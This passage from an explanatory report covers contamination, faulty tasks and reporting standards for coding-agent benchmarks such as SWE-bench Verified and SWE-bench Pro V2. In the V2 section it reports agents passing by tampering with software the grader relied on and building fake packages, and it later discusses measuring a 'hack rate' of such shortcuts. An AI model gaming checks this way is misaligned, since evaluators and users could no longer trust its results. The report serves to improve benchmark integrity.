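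Broader guidance is still in development. In January 2026, CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 for public comment. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's document does not cover interpreting results or testing agents. For agents, it refers readers to other sources, including NIST's draft and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, so it adds no international rule for reporting a coding agent's score.

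### Publishing only clean scores

Epoch AI publishes a single score from a test in which, according to its SWE-bench Verified page, it deletes all history dated after the original bug report and blocks network access. CAISI has similarly decided to run coding tests fully offline. Agents in its evaluations had used the internet mostly to install software, so an offline coding test needs to include the necessary packages. CAISI allows some internet access in cybersecurity tests, where it had seen agents consult documentation and use online tools for legitimate purposes.

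This makes new scores harder to compare with older ones. Epoch handles the problem with version numbers and a public list of changes. When it overhauled its harness in February 2026, it called the new version 2.0.0, retested key models and removed older results from its default graph. For each smaller change since then, it has said that it doesn't expect the change to affect existing scores. It also estimates that leaving out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its system could change a score by at most 3.2 points. For GPT-5 mini, the difference on another leaderboard was only 0.1 points.

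SWE-bench also reports a version number for one of its comparisons, in which every model runs in the same minimal harness. It warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of the harness aren't necessarily comparable, because version 2 passes commands differently. The number identifies only the harness, so readers can't use it to tell whether the images contained later commits.

Retesting older models is the best way to make scores comparable, but it is possible only while those models are available. If a developer withdraws a proprietary model before it is retested, its only score may remain the one measured with the leak open.

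### OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified

Blocking shortcuts in the test environment doesn't fix unfair tasks or remove memorized solutions from a model. OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified, gave those two problems as its reasons when it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, while others checked for features that the description never mentioned. OpenAI considered the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. It chose the 138 because they were hard, so the other 362 tasks probably have fewer faults.

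*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* later measured Claude Opus 5 at 96.6% with the internet blocked, which is higher than the roughly 84% an honest score could reach if no model could solve those 82 tasks fairly. The model failed only about 17 tasks, so it must have passed at least 65 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed what the tests required, or some of the tasks may have been easier than OpenAI's reviewers thought.

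OpenAI gives an example of memory helping on a Django task, which required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had been added around version 4.1, and used it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, a separate AI judge checked the strongest cases for leaks.

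OpenAI made its new models harder to compare with old ones by no longer reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It argues that the comparison had lost its value because higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The scores in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* suggest that not all developers followed. The paper lists no published SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4, but it lists 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, which came out after OpenAI's appeal.

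OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the models it tested had memorized much less of it and none could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But the benchmark's public images leaked later commits, and many of its tasks were faulty. Dan and colleagues note that by July OpenAI itself estimated that about 30% were broken.

### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

Dan and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, published a repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, in October 2026. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks individually and discarded 89, leaving 642. The most common repairs changed the grading set-up, such as by restricting a test run to the relevant part of a project so that it no longer ran out of memory.

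If a test checked something the instructions left out, the engineers changed the instructions rather than the test. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the change only if that solution passed. If the test itself was faulty, the team usually discarded the task.

V2 also closes the shortcuts. The agent can reach only the service that runs the model, and the images contain no later commits. The original harness graded each solution in the environment where the agent had worked, so an agent could pass by tampering with software the grader relied on. Some agents that couldn't download a package made a fake one instead. V2 copies only the agent's code changes into a fresh environment and grades them there.

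| System | V2 (642 tasks) | Hard split (51 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K3, mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Scores rose even though the shortcuts had been removed. On the original tasks with leaky images, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* measured Opus 5 at 79.5%, or about 581 of 731 tasks. Even if all 581 were among the 642 tasks that remain, the model would have solved only 91% of those, compared with 99.4% now. Discarding bad tasks therefore can't account for the last eight or nine points. The studies used different harnesses, which may explain part of the rise, but the repairs clearly mattered. Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions for 27 tasks, 18 of which had defeated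 every set-up they tried on the original version. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of them.

A score measured after closing the leak may still be inaccurate. On the original SWE-bench Pro, the leak raised scores and the faulty tasks lowered them, so a team that fixes only one of these problems may get a less accurate score than if it had fixed neither.

To repair the benchmark, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that the final audits had flagged, about two hours per task. That doesn't include the earlier rounds of repair or the cost of running the models.

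V2 is also nearly saturated, which limits its use for comparing the best models. Dan and colleagues reply that most systems in use are weaker than these, and that a test on which every task is solvable also helps to compare cost and speed or catch faults in a new version of an agent. The Hard split separates weaker models more clearly. GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by two points on the full set and by 31 on the Hard split. But the team selected the Hard tasks partly because models had failed them, which can exaggerate the weaknesses of the models used in the selection.

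Scores are again harder to compare, since a SWE-bench Pro score can now come from the original, from V2 or from another repair called SWE-Bench Pro Verified. The team behind Verified refined 102 tasks and blocked a list of websites instead of nearly the whole network. Dan and colleagues recommend numbering each version and releasing all the grades, so that others can work out which tasks changed a score.

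### A reporting row for SWE-Lego-32B

Together, these proposals suggest what to report beside a score. The table below lists this information for SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B with one attempt per task. "Blank" means the information wasn't published with the pair of scores.

| Entry | SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | How to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | Complete |
| Harness | OpenHands, version blank | Check the released test scripts |
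| Images | Older for A, latest available for B, exact versions blank | Record the identifier of each image |
| Network access | Blank | State whether it was on, and any blocked sites |
| Prompt | Blank | Check the released test scripts |
| Attempts | One per task, apparently in a single run | Repeat the runs |
| Leak-open score (A) | 57.6% (288 tasks) | Complete |
| Leak-closed score (B) | 52.6% (263 tasks) | Complete |
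| Gap | 5.0 points, paired 95% interval blank | Publish which tasks passed in each run |
| Hack rate | Blank | Review the leak-open trajectories |
| Judge | Blank | Name the judge and check a sample by hand |

If the network entry shows that the agents had internet access, A and B may each include fixes copied from the web, and the five-point gap between them would reflect only the effect of the Git history. If the agents had no access, B is close to what Epoch AI would call a clean score.

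Publishing which tasks passed would be the easiest improvement. A list of 500 passes and failures for each run contains no code, so the objection to publishing trajectories doesn't apply. Readers could also use the list to replace the rough interval calculated earlier, from less than one point to more than nine, with one based on the actual results.

Measuring the hack rate takes more work because someone has to review 500 trajectories. If the team didn't keep them, it has to run the model again on the old images. Outsiders could also do this because SWE-Lego's weights are public. The NVIDIA team reported the network setting, prompt, number of attempts, shortcut rate and judges for each condition in its experiment, which shows that a single study can provide most of these entries.

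Few results tables have room for eleven columns, so a shorter entry could read "57.6 / 52.6, old / new images, OpenHands, network unknown, one run, hack rate unknown". Later papers copied only SWE-Lego's B scores into their tables, so at least the image version and network setting should appear in the same cell as the number.
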